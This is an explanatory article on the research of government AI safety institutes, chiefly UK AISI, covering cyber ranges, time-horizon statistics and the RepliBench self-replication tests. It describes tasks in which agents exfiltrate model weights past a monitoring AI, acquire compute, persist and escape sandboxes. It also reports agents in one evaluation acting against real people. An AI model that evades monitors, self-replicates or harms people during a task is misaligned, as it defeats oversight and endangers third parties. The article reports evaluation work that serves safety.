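# The Research Function of AI Safety Institutes

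## What AI safety institutes are and what their research is for

An AI safety institute is a government body that employs technical experts to study the most advanced AI systems and their risks. The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first two in November 2023. Japan followed in February 2024, and by that autumn the European Union, Canada, France and Singapore had bodies with overlapping tasks. The British and American institutes lead the research. They test AI models, publish testing methods and look for ways to make models safer, but they have no power to order companies to do anything.

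The British institute opened as the AI Safety Institute and became the AI Security Institute in February 2025 (UK AISI under either name). The American institute was the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI) until June 2025, when it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It was renamed again in the autumn of 2026, but most of its work since mid-2025 is under the name CAISI.

The institutes mostly study frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable of their time. A general-purpose model can write software, answer questions about chemistry and hold a conversation without separate training for each. A model that counted as frontier in 2023 would not count now, because newer models are more capable.

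### From taskforce to institute

*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024), a policy brief, traces the institutes to April 2023, when the British government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce, with an initial £100 million, to concentrate its work on the most advanced models. (A foundation model is a large model that developers can adapt to many uses.) The government renamed the taskforce the Frontier AI Taskforce in September. The prime minister announced the permanent institute on 26 October, according to *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update* (Donelan, 2023), a letter from the technology secretary to a House of Lords committee. Her department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), published the institute's founding paper on 2 November, the second day of the international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park.

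The institute kept the taskforce's research team, advisory board and chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth. According to the founding paper, DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the department kept the taskforce's work on finding uses for AI in public services and strengthening British AI capabilities. That left the institute with safety research and evaluations.

The institute was small at first. In his third progress report, *AI Safety Institute*, Hogarth (2024) counted 23 technical researchers in February 2024 and hoped for 50 to 60 by the end of the year. He also reported that the team's combined experience with frontier AI had grown from 150 to 168 years between November and January. By then the team had begun testing models from leading companies before their release. Nine companies had agreed at Bletchley to work with governments on such tests.

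### What the British institute set out to do

DSIT gave the institute a mission to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity from rapid and unexpected advances in AI". Such a surprise could occur if a company released a model and officials learned only afterwards that it could help someone plan a cyber-attack. Research under this mission is meant to give early warning, first to the government.

Donelan argued that governments should test AI models even though companies already test their own, because company tests followed no common standard of quality or consistency. Tests that touch on national security also require very sensitive knowledge that only governments hold, and they could create legal problems for a private firm. She added that ministers would regulate badly unless they understood the technology better. DSIT also said that most evaluations of the most advanced systems took place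 inside the companies that built them, and that nobody outside could verify the results.

The founding paper set out three functions to begin with: evaluating advanced AI systems, driving foundational safety research, and exchanging information.

An evaluation is a planned test of what an AI system can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. DSIT named four areas for the early evaluations. Researchers would look at capabilities that could help an attacker, for example in cybercrime, biology or chemistry. They would study effects on society, such as manipulation and biased outputs. They would try to break developers' safeguards. They would also look for signs that people might lose control of a system, such as an ability to copy itself or deceive its operators.

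For that last area, DSIT referred to "abilities and tendencies", which researchers now call capabilities and propensities. A capability is something a model can do, while a propensity is something it tends to do when left to choose. A model may be able to deceive an operator when a tester instructs it to, but never do so unprompted. Capabilities and propensities require different tests, and a finding about one provides little evidence about the other.

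The distinction matters most for agents. An agent is an AI model with tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and permission to take many steps towards a goal on its own. An ordinary chatbot answers a question about flights with text, whereas an agent can book a flight on the airline's site. Its mistakes and choices then affect the world before a person has seen them.

Pre-deployment testing evaluates a model before its developer releases it to the public. For example, according to Araujo and colleagues, the AI company Anthropic gave UK AISI access to Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in June 2024, and UK AISI shared its results with US AISI. Testing at this stage is valuable because the developer can still fix weaknesses before release. But the government has no right to demand access, so the tests depend on the developer's consent.

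DSIT included foundational research in the plan because it doubted that evaluations would be enough, warning that they might have "fundamental limitations" as a way of assessing risk. Its examples of this research included secure methods for training a model further on sensitive data, better evaluations, and new approaches to building safer systems. It also singled out the problem that evaluators can underestimate a system's capabilities. DSIT said the institute should take up research that universities and companies could not do or were not doing.

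Information exchange covered voluntary channels between companies, governments, researchers and the public. Competition law and worries about intellectual property limit what AI firms can tell one another, so DSIT thought the institute could act as a trusted go-between. The institute also became the secretariat for an international scientific report on AI safety led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

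The paper also stated that the institute "is not a regulator", would not designate any system as safe, and would take no responsibility for decisions to release a model. Under DSIT's definition, evaluations are not a pass/fail test. These limits have as much to do with the testing method as with politics. Testers who fail to find a dangerous capability may have looked in the wrong place or not tried hard enough, and DSIT conceded that evaluations might not reveal the limits of what a system can do. The institute therefore produces evidence, and a company or a minister has to decide how to act on it.

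### The American institute

The US government announced its own institute in the same month, November 2023, and put it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards. In 2024 it had $10 million in funding and around a dozen staff, according to Araujo and colleagues. Its first strategy, of May 2024, set three goals: advance the science of AI safety, spread good safety practice, and support the institutions and communities working on AI safety.

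Like UK AISI, US AISI had to negotiate for access to models, and in August 2024 it signed agreements on research, testing and evaluation with Anthropic and OpenAI. Its host agency, which writes voluntary guidelines for industry, also shaped the institute. UK AISI, by contrast, sat directly in a ministry and left the setting of standards to others.

### The 2024 description of their research

Araujo, Fort and Guest wrote their brief in October 2024, less than a year after the first announcements. They grouped the British, American and Japanese institutes as a "first wave" and found that all three were governmental, technical and focused on safety, with no regulatory powers. In their account these institutes have three core functions:

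- **Research** means technical work that adds to knowledge about the safety of advanced AI.
- **Standards** work is more prescriptive, and aims to influence what companies and governments do through guidelines and protocols.
- **Cooperation** means linking governments, companies and outside researchers, at home and abroad, including through an international network of institutes.

Evaluations are central to the institutes' work on research, standards and international cooperation. As research, they test a model for dangerous capabilities in a way that others can repeat. A widely accepted test can become the basis of a standard, and it gives officials in different countries a shared way to describe their concerns. Each function also extends beyond evaluations. Research, for example, includes foundational safety work and efforts to build up the field through partnerships and grants.

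The institutes' research has been described as "mainly empirical and problem-oriented". Empirical here means that researchers learn by running systems and recording what happens. In spring 2024, for example, UK AISI tested models to find out whether they could help with cyber-attacks, rather than reasoning from theory about what they should be able to do.

Problem-oriented work starts from a decision that somebody has to make. For example, in July 2024 US AISI published draft guidance on managing the risk that people misuse powerful models. It covers the main kinds of threat, how a developer might set a threshold for unacceptable risk, and how to keep a model from being stolen. A company could act on the guidance directly, and Araujo and colleagues placed it at the applied end of research, close to policy advice.

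The word "mainly" matters in that phrase. Another of the paper's examples is UK AISI's exploration of safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Deciding what would make such an argument sound is partly conceptual work. The description was also based on a short record. By the paper's own account, only the UK had published significant work on concrete evaluations, and the evidence for the US came largely from plans. Japan's institute had said explicitly that it would do no research and development, and it intended to draw on other institutes' evaluations. In practice, the description covers two institutes, one of which had barely begun to publish.

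The brief is also in tension with DSIT's founding paper for the British institute. Araujo and colleagues valued evaluations because passing or failing one "should lead to predefined actions". DSIT had said that the institute's evaluations were not pass/fail tests and did not set conditions for release. Both positions can hold only if someone other than the institute sets the actions in advance, such as a company in its own safety policy.

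### Changes since 2025

In February 2025 the British government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute* lists the renamed institute's partners, including the Home Office, the National Cyber Security Centre and the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, and reports plans for a new team on criminal misuse. Security had been within the institute's scope since 2023, so this was a shift of emphasis. The shift is partly visible in the institute's current description of its research, which gives examples including cyber misuse, safeguards, human influence and the control of systems that may not behave as intended. The examples do not include bias and discrimination, which DSIT named among its evaluation priorities in 2023.

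The American change came on 3 June 2025 and was sharper in tone. The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* presented the new CAISI as "pro-innovation" and "pro-science". Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* quotes Lutnick's complaint about censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". CAISI's mandate still centres on evaluation. It makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, focusing on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign adversaries' AI systems, including for possible hidden backdoors. Its duty to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad has little to do with research.

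The third American name comes from an executive order that President Trump signed on 29 September 2026, which directs federal agencies to write "super intelligence" where they used to write "artificial intelligence". ExecutiveGov's *DOE, NIH, Biohub Sign Pact on Biology Super Intelligence* explains that the order applies the new term to the same technologies as before, so it does not imply a machine cleverer than people. The title of CAISI's official page now gives its name as NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, and the new name was in use by 12 October.

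On 22 July 2026 the new British prime minister, Andy Burnham, abolished DSIT and divided its work among other departments. Under the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, UK AISI moved to the Cabinet Office, along with responsibility for AI strategy and public-sector AI adoption. (The reorganisation also created an "AI Taskforce" for strategy and growth, which is separate from the 2023 taskforce.) In *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, a comment for the Institute for Government, Dunlop called the break-up a mistake that would lose time and scatter expertise. Her criticism concerns AI policy across government, not the institute's research specifically. The AI Security Institute now states its mission as equipping governments with "a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI", and says that it also develops and tests mitigations.

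### Money and people

UK AISI reports an annual budget of £66 million, more than 100 technical staff, over £15 million in grants for outside research, and priority access to publicly funded supercomputers. Under the founding paper, the taskforce's 2024–25 funding was to continue each year for the rest of the decade, as long as it was needed. Araujo and colleagues listed the British funding as £100 million until 2030, which is now far too low, since the institute would spend that in less than two years at its current budget. In an August 2026 job advertisement, UK AISI called itself the world's largest and best-funded team of its kind. That is its own claim, but none of the other government bodies in the 2024 brief had comparable funding.

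The American centre, CAISI, received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two years before, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Congress set the amount as a maximum, "up to" $10 million. In the *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), members of Congress asked for continued support and noted that NIST as a whole received $1.85 billion, of which $55 million was for AI research and measurement. Most of NIST's money for AI research therefore goes to work outside the centre.

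Estimates of the funding gap between the two institutes vary. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, a commentary from July 2026, gives UK AISI almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) puts the American budget at about one-eighth of the British one. The second ratio fits the official figures better, because £66 million would be more than six times $10 million even if a pound were worth only one dollar. The Associated Press also reported that the American centre had no permanent leader in November 2026. The head of NIST was acting director and some officials reported informally to the White House, which has raised doubts about the centre's independence.

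The American centre may get more money. H.R. 9363, a bill before Congress, would write the centre into law and give it $20 million a year. The House science committee approved the bill unanimously in June 2026. Its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre needs closer to $100 million. He proposed that figure in committee but withdrew it, arguing that nobody could yet say exactly what the centre would require.

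## How a feared harm is turned into a test of what a model can do

UK AISI begins most of its tests by describing a harm it wants to prevent. A worry such as "AI could help hackers" is too vague to test, because it doesn't specify which hackers, what they would attack, or what they can already do without AI. The institute therefore works out what abilities a model would need for the harm to happen, then sets the model tasks that require them. The first part of this work is describing who might cause a harm, by what route and with what means, which security specialists call threat modelling.

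### From a scenario to a report

UK AISI's *Our Research Agenda*, published in May 2025, gives the fullest account of the procedure for cyber-attacks. Staff draw up risk scenarios with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's authority on cyber-security, and other security partners. They then list the capabilities a model would need to make each scenario possible. For a scenario in which a gang breaks into a company's network, the list might include finding weaknesses in software and writing tools to exploit them. Staff also estimate how much expertise an attacker would need to get those capabilities out of the model. The institute also wants to know which capabilities are bottlenecks, since a model that provides one could make a whole scenario feasible.

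For loss-of-control scenarios, in which the AI system itself causes the harm, the institute borrows methods from the nuclear and aviation industries. Fault tree analysis starts with an accident and works backwards through the failures that could have led to it. System-theoretic process analysis looks at the controls on a system and the circumstances in which they would fail. Staff also ask developers which controls they use or plan to use. Any capability that would let a model get round those controls becomes something to test for.

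For each capability, testers write tasks of rising difficulty, up to roughly the level of a professional, because a task that every model passes or every model fails cannot show progress. By May 2025, the cyber team had more than 80 automated evaluations, covering skills such as finding unknown weaknesses in software and developing malware.

A model's score is easier to interpret alongside a human baseline, which is the result that people with known training achieve on the same task. On one set of biology questions in UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), people with doctorates scored 38%. A model that scored 50% would be well ahead of these experts, though its score would look mediocre without the baseline.

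Most testing is automatic. Software gives the model its tools and task, records the model's actions and checks the outcome. UK AISI normally repeats each task ten times per model, because the same model can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. The computing budget and grading method also affect the score.

Automatic tests are quick enough to run before a release, but they often underestimate what a model can do. UK AISI therefore also has teams of cyber and AI specialists work directly with the model on open-ended problems and find out how little human help an agent needs to finish a task. This is closer to how a skilled attacker would use a model. It matters because an agent that succeeds after one hint is more dangerous than one that can't do the task at all, even though both score zero when working alone.

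The results go to officials in the British and American governments, national security partners and the developer, while the public sees less. The institute does not disclose the details of its high-risk tasks, so outsiders cannot rerun them. Araujo and colleagues counted repeatability among the merits of the institutes' tests, but secrecy limits it in the areas where the stakes are highest.

UK AISI's work on ordinary crime differs in measuring a model's propensity to comply more than its capability. With government partners, the institute wrote requests for technical help with crimes, reworded them to make a large set, and gave them to a variety of models. An AI model then graded each reply as "substantial", "unsubstantial" or a refusal. A model that answers willingly may still give bad advice, or advice that a search engine would have found. The institute acknowledges that the tests so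 far cover only compliance with single text requests.

### RepliBench and the parts of self-replication

One feared loss-of-control scenario is a model that copies itself onto computers its operators do not control and keeps running there. To test for this, UK AISI breaks the top-level capability into sub-capabilities and arranges them in a directed acyclic graph, a diagram whose arrows run from a broad capability to the narrower ones it depends on and never loop back. Testers then write tasks for the narrower capabilities, because a full attempt on the open internet would be reckless and a single pass or fail would not show how close a model had come.

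RepliBench, which the institute released in April 2025, applies this method to self-replication. It has four domains:

- **Obtaining weights** means getting hold of the trained parameters that make up a model.
- **Obtaining compute** means acquiring computers to run it on, and the money to pay for them.
- **Replicating onto compute** means getting a working copy running on those computers.
- **Persisting** means keeping access to them over time.

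Some tasks require the agent to pass financial services' identity checks or buy computing time from a cloud provider. Another requires it to smuggle out a model's weights while doing a legitimate job, without a second AI model detecting it. Testers often build simulated websites and networks for such tasks. The research agenda gives the benchmark's size as 50 tasks, while the Trends Report gives it as 20 evaluations, presumably because one evaluation can contain several tasks.

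UK AISI tracks 11 of the 20 evaluations over time. The best model of early 2023 succeeded on them less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two frontier models succeeded more than 60% of the time. By domain, the best results in the third quarter of 2025 were 84% for obtaining compute, 80% for obtaining weights and 70% for persisting, but only 46% for replicating onto compute, which means getting a copy to run on a new machine.

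A real attempt would have to succeed at every stage in turn. If the four scores were independent probabilities, the whole chain would succeed about 22% of the time (0.84 × 0.80 × 0.46 × 0.70). That estimate is probably too high, because the tasks are simplified, the best scores may belong to different models, and a real copy would also have to avoid detection. The institute thought models were unlikely to succeed under real conditions and had seen no evidence of a model spontaneously trying to replicate.

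The method is limited because the graph contains only the routes to replication that its designers thought of. UK AISI has kept adding tests in this area. In March 2026 it introduced SandboxEscapeBench, which measures whether agents can break out of the sealed software environments meant to contain them.

### Single cyber tasks

The institute's cyber tests have developed furthest. The most basic are a suite of narrow tasks, many of them "capture-the-flag" challenges, in which the model must find and exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. Grading is simple because it only requires checking whether the model produced the right text. By spring 2026 the suite had 95 tasks, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. They test skills such as cryptography, attacks on websites and reverse engineering (working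 out how a program functions without its source code).

The tasks have four levels, defined by the experience a person would need: technical non-expert, apprentice (less than a year), practitioner and expert (typically more than ten years). In late 2023 models completed fewer than 9% of apprentice tasks. By the third quarter of 2025 the best models averaged 50%. No model had completed any expert task before April 2025. A year later Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of them, according to UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

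OpenAI's GPT-5.5 caught up within weeks. Digital Watch reports that it scored 71.4% on the expert tasks in the institute's advanced suite, against 68.6% for Mythos Preview and 52.4% for the earlier GPT-5.4. The two published figures for Mythos Preview are further apart than the two leading models' scores, so the models' order means little. It matters more that two companies reached this level at almost the same time. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the institute thinks hacking ability increasingly emerges as a by-product of general improvements in programming and autonomy. If so, a developer cannot avoid it simply by leaving hacking out of the training.

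Narrow tasks reveal little about whether a model could carry out a whole attack. In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a talk on the institute's move away from public capture-the-flag challenges, Ghanem (2025) said that such challenges are unrealistic and limited in complexity, and that they seldom represent defenders' monitoring. An attacker also has to chain dozens of steps across many machines, and an early mistake can spoil every later step.

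### Simulated networks

A cyber range is a simulated network that agents can attack safely. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the structure of the institute's best-known range, The Last Ones, which imitates a company's network. The agent has to steal sensitive data from a protected internal database. The attack has 32 steps in nine groups, including scouting the network, stealing credentials such as passwords, and moving from one machine to the next. The agent alternates between reasoning and acting, using standard security-testing tools and up to 100 million tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes. UK AISI estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours.

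In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the range, in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 of the 32 steps across all ten, while the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. In May, according to UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the range in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10, up from the 2 of 10 first reported at the end of April.

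With only ten attempts, chance alone could explain a rise from three successes to six. The stronger evidence of improvement comes from Cooling Tower, a range that includes operational technology, the computers that control industrial equipment. The April version of Mythos Preview never completed it, but the newer version did in 3 of 10 attempts. The April version's failure showed little about its ability to attack industrial equipment, because it got stuck in the ordinary office systems.

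Both ranges are easier than a real target. The agent starts with access to a network that has vulnerabilities for it to find. There are no active defenders or security software, and the agent is not penalized for setting off alarms. A noisy attack can therefore succeed on the range even if a competent security team would have stopped it within the first hour. UK AISI concluded from the April results only that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had gained access.

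*AgentCyberRange* (2026), a study from the Nuwa Frontier AI Safety Lab, found a similar gap. It tested frontier systems on several ranges, where they could exploit real weaknesses in web software and change their attack code to get past a machine's defences. But results varied greatly from run to run, and the systems tended to fail at long chains of steps and left warning signs when defences were active. The study concluded in June 2026 that such systems were still far from being able to carry out a whole attack reliably.

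### A range without a planted route

UK AISI then built harder ranges in consultation with the NCSC. The hardest, Zero Energy, simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes separate corporate, management and research systems, with protections that include encrypted or signed internal traffic and a dedicated computer for administrators. The designers did not plant an attack route through the network. The agents' only instruction was to gain administrative control of the research systems.

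The Zero Energy cyber range took five months to build, and UK AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced on 1 December that the two OpenAI models had solved it in every completed run. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11, with an infrastructure fault ending its twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every run.

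GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and its fastest took just over five hours. The agents formed hypotheses about how the systems worked, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. The institute had not seen this behavior on its earlier ranges. The models also found routes that the designers had not thought of, which is relevant to the weakness of tests like RepliBench.

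It is less clear how far the result carries over to real networks. A misconfigured router let the agents reach protected internal services from the start, so they didn't have to break in from outside, although they still had no login. The range had automatic security software but no human or AI defenders. An important Windows protection was off because it did not work well in the simulation. OpenAI's safeguards against cyber misuse, which would be on for the public, were disabled.

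The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that UK AISI called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling". That is a fair description of the effort involved, since a bigger budget, better tools or a human guide could improve the results. However, the router error made the test easier, and nobody yet knows how often the models would succeed from outside the network. The next version will test starting positions both inside and outside it.

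Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the test does not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-secured organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team. But he also said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones (Infosecurity Magazine, *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*).

*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, from Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI systems, offers a check from outside government. Irregular gave models objectives to achieve against current commercial software and hardware, also without planted weaknesses. Success on its easy challenges rose from 14% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% with GPT-6 Astra, and on medium ones from 15% to 30%. These results support the finding of a large advance between the two models, but the change is smaller than one from no successes to complete success.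 When a test counts only completed attempts, an improvement at each step can look like a sudden leap.

Realistic ranges also carry risks for the testers. In August 2026, UK AISI reported that agents in a cyber evaluation had acted against real people, and it paused its highest-risk cyber tests until it had tightened its controls (*Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026).

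### Measuring ability in human time

The pass rate on a fixed set of tasks stops being informative once models pass nearly all of them. Another measure is a model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete with a given probability. Task length is measured by how long a human expert would take. METR, an American research non-profit, developed the method, and UK AISI uses it for cyber tasks.

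Testers first assign each task a human completion time, *t*. UK AISI timed experts on more than a third of its narrow tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. The model then attempts every task several times. Its successes and failures are fitted with a logistic curve, an S-shaped function that turns the logarithm of the human time into a probability of success:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

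Here *h* is the 50% time horizon. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and the probability is one half. The number *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Because of the logarithm, going from a one-minute task to a two-minute one counts as the same increase in difficulty as going from one hour to two.

The same curve gives the horizon for any other level of reliability. For 80%, β(log₂ h − log₂ t) must equal the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39, so the 80% horizon is h × 2^(−1.39/β). If a model has a 50% horizon of one hour and β is 0.7, its 80% horizon is about 15 minutes, so two horizons are comparable only if they use the same success rate.

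UK AISI estimated that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes on tasks like those in the narrow suite, with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task. The 16 minutes refers to how long the tasks take a human, not how long the agent can work.

To find a trend, researchers plot the horizons of the leading models against their release dates and fit an exponential curve. If the horizon doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(12/d) in a year. In November 2025 UK AISI estimated a doubling time of 8 months, or a yearly factor of about 2.8. In February 2026 it estimated 4.7 months, or a factor of about 5.9. A horizon of 16 minutes would grow to 45 minutes in a year at the slower rate and to 94 minutes at the faster one. Over two years the factors would be 8 and about 34.

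The two estimates may differ partly because they cover different periods. The February figure starts in late 2024, when reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, appeared. The Trends Report's chart for the November figure also includes earlier models, and the report described 8 months as an upper bound.

METR's data cover software engineering, but other researchers have made similar estimates for cyber tasks. In *Extending cyber task horizons*, Peters (2025) fitted curves to five collections of cyber tasks, gave each model one attempt per task, and relied heavily on AI assistance to estimate how long the tasks take humans. Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, worked with ten professional security experts, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

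| Estimate | Tasks | Doubling time | Yearly factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, November 2025 | Cyber | 8 months | 2.8 |
| UK AISI, February 2026 | Cyber, since late 2024 | 4.7 months | 5.9 |
| Peters | Cyber | About 5 months | 5.3 |
| Lyptus Research | Cyber, since 2024 | 5.7 months | 4.3 |
| METR data, as UK AISI calculates it | Software, since late 2024 | 4.2 months | 7.2 |

These estimates agree fairly well on recent growth, but they all use METR's method, so they would share any fault in it. One possible fault is the assumption that the time a task takes a person measures how hard it is for a model. Models struggle with some tasks that people do quickly, and they easily complete others that people find hard.

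The cyber suite is also becoming too easy for the newest models. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both beat the February trend, but the suite has only six tasks that take people eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12 hours. Mythos Preview completed all six every time. When a model rarely fails, it is hard to tell at what task length its success rate begins to fall, so the estimated horizon becomes very uncertain. This is partly why UK AISI keeps the token limit low. Without the limit, success rates are too high to calculate a horizon. The figures are therefore useful for comparing models over time, but they understate what a well-funded user could achieve.

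### The first joint tests

In April 2024 the British and American institutes agreed to test models together and share access to them. According to UK AISI's list of posts, they published their first joint pre-deployment evaluation, of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 19 November and their second, of OpenAI's o1, on 18 December. The reports showed publicly that two governments could examine a named model together before its release.

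The tests came when reasoning models were new, and the o1 series was among the first. UK AISI's faster trend in cyber capabilities begins in late 2024, and in the same quarter models first averaged more than 20% on its apprentice-level cyber tasks. A pre-deployment test describes one version of a model at one moment, and results from that period soon went out of date.

### Two years of results

The Frontier AI Trends Report of December 2025 was UK AISI's first public analysis of how its results had changed over time. It drew on tests of more than 30 frontier systems since November 2023. Most of its charts do not name the models, because the aim was to show the overall trend rather than rank developers.

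One of the clearest improvements was in software tasks. In late 2023 the best models succeeded less than 5% of the time on tasks that would take a person an hour or more. By mid-2025 the rate was 42%. The longest cyber tasks that models could handle also grew, from under ten minutes of human time in early 2023 to more than an hour. Performance on the institute's cyber ranges was still uneven, however. Of the first three stages of one range, models increasingly completed the easiest but seldom the other two. Four months later, Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones, one of the institute's ranges.

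During 2024, models overtook people with doctorates on the institute's open-ended chemistry and biology questions. According to the report, the best models scored up to 60% higher than the experts in relative terms, or about 61% compared with the biology experts' 38%. On questions about why an experiment had gone wrong, the best models scored almost 90% higher than the experts. Models could also write workable laboratory instructions by late 2024, but they still struggled to complete some biological design tasks from start to finish. Because laboratory work involves more than written answers, the institute also runs studies in which novices carry out experiments with AI help.

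The report warns readers not to treat these trends as a forecast. The improvements appear across several kinds of task, so they are unlikely to come from a quirk of one test. But all the tests come from one institute, and readers have to take the results of the most sensitive ones on trust.

### Tests in isolation and harm in the world

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies the social effects of data and AI, objected to this approach in *Safety first?* (May 2024). It argued that testing a model in isolation is a poor way to predict the harm it will do in the world, because harm depends on who uses a system, for what purpose, and with what protections. A model that solves expert hacking tasks might never reach a criminal who could use it, while one with unremarkable scores could do serious damage if a public body used it to decide who receives benefits.

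UK AISI has responded partly by making its tests more realistic. It has moved from single challenges to ranges, and then to a hardened range, which brings the tests closer to the conditions of an attack. The institute has also tried models on a real system. UK AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week exercise in which staff used models to look for errors in the set-up of the institute's own cloud platform. This showed how models perform on a system that people depend on, though the task was defensive and the owner had given permission.

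The institute has also begun to study how people use AI. UK AISI analysed 177,000 tools built for AI agents to learn what tasks agents carry out, and ran a pilot study of how much AI helps workers with common tasks. This research addresses the objection more directly than a better range could, because it examines actual use. It still covers a small part of the problem. Information about how criminals use AI is hard to get, and the 2025 research agenda listed the analysis of criminal prompts, with developers and the police, as future work.

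Evidence since spring 2026 partly supports both sides. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reports the sceptics' point that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests, yet its launch brought no catastrophe. High scores evidently do not lead straight to disaster. Safeguards may have held, or attackers may have needed more time. By December, The Jakarta Post had reported separate AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department, although it did not say how much the AI had contributed.

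The Ada Lovelace Institute's objection therefore still applies to any direct inference from a score to an amount of harm. It is weaker against the claim that the tests give early warning, which was their original purpose. Defenders have reason to prepare if a model can complete an attack with expert help and its safeguards off, and a model that fails even under those conditions is unlikely to carry out an attack alone. Measuring how much the models could help a human attacker would help to connect capability with harm, but Help Net Security notes that UK AISI did not measure this in the Zero Energy tests.

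## How the institutes make test results reliable

A model's success rate on a test depends partly on the testers' choices. They decide which tasks to include, how often to run each, and what tools and computing budget to give the model. They often have another AI model do the grading. Two laboratories that make these choices differently can report different scores for the same model.

UK AISI's 2025 research agenda describes evaluation as a young field with immature tools, haphazard data analysis and no agreed methods or vocabulary. The institute's Science of Evaluations team works to make test results more reliable. It stress-tests the claims that the institute makes from its own tests, assesses other organisations' measurements and writes statistical software that anyone can use.

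Cost makes test results less reliable. A single agent task can use hundreds of dollars' worth of tokens, so testers use few tasks and repeat each one, which provides less information than it appears to. Testers also put more work into some models than others, and automatic graders make mistakes.

### Why 300 runs can be worth 55

Suppose a model attempts each of a test's 30 tasks ten times, the number of repeats UK AISI normally uses, and succeeds in half of the 300 runs. The standard error is the typical gap between a measured rate and the true one. The textbook formula for it, √(p(1 − p)/N), gives 2.9 percentage points for a success rate p of 0.5 and N = 300 runs.

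That formula assumes that runs are independent, like coin tosses. But a model that has failed a task nine times will probably fail the tenth time too, so the last run adds little information. Statisticians describe this with a correlation, ρ, between runs of the same task. At ρ = 0 the runs are independent, and at ρ = 1 all runs of a task have the same result.

With *n* tasks and *m* runs of each, the number of independent runs that would carry the same information is:

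n·m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

The formula follows from the variance of an average. If a single run has variance σ², the average of *m* correlated runs has variance σ²(1 + (m − 1)ρ)/m, and averaging over *n* separate tasks divides that by *n*. For 30 tasks, ten runs per task and a correlation of 0.5, the effective sample size is 300/5.5, or about 55. The standard error is then 6.8 points, compared with 2.9 if all 300 runs were independent, and the 95% margin of error is about 13 points either side instead of about 6.

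| Tasks | Runs of each | Total runs | Equivalent independent runs | Standard error at 50% success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10 | 300 | 55 | 6.8 points |
| 30 | 20 | 600 | 57 | 6.6 points |
| 60 | 5 | 300 | 100 | 5.0 points |
| 300 | 1 | 300 | 300 | 2.9 points |

Doubling the number of repeats barely helps. At this correlation, 30 tasks can't provide more information than 60 independent runs, no matter how often each task is repeated. Adding tasks helps much more, but a realistic cyber task can take weeks or months to build.

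The correction matters when testers want to know how a model would do on similar tasks. UK AISI wants to know this because the 30 tasks represent a much larger set of things an attacker might try. If testers cared only about these 30 tasks, the standard error would be about 2.0 points, because the choice of tasks would no longer be a source of error.

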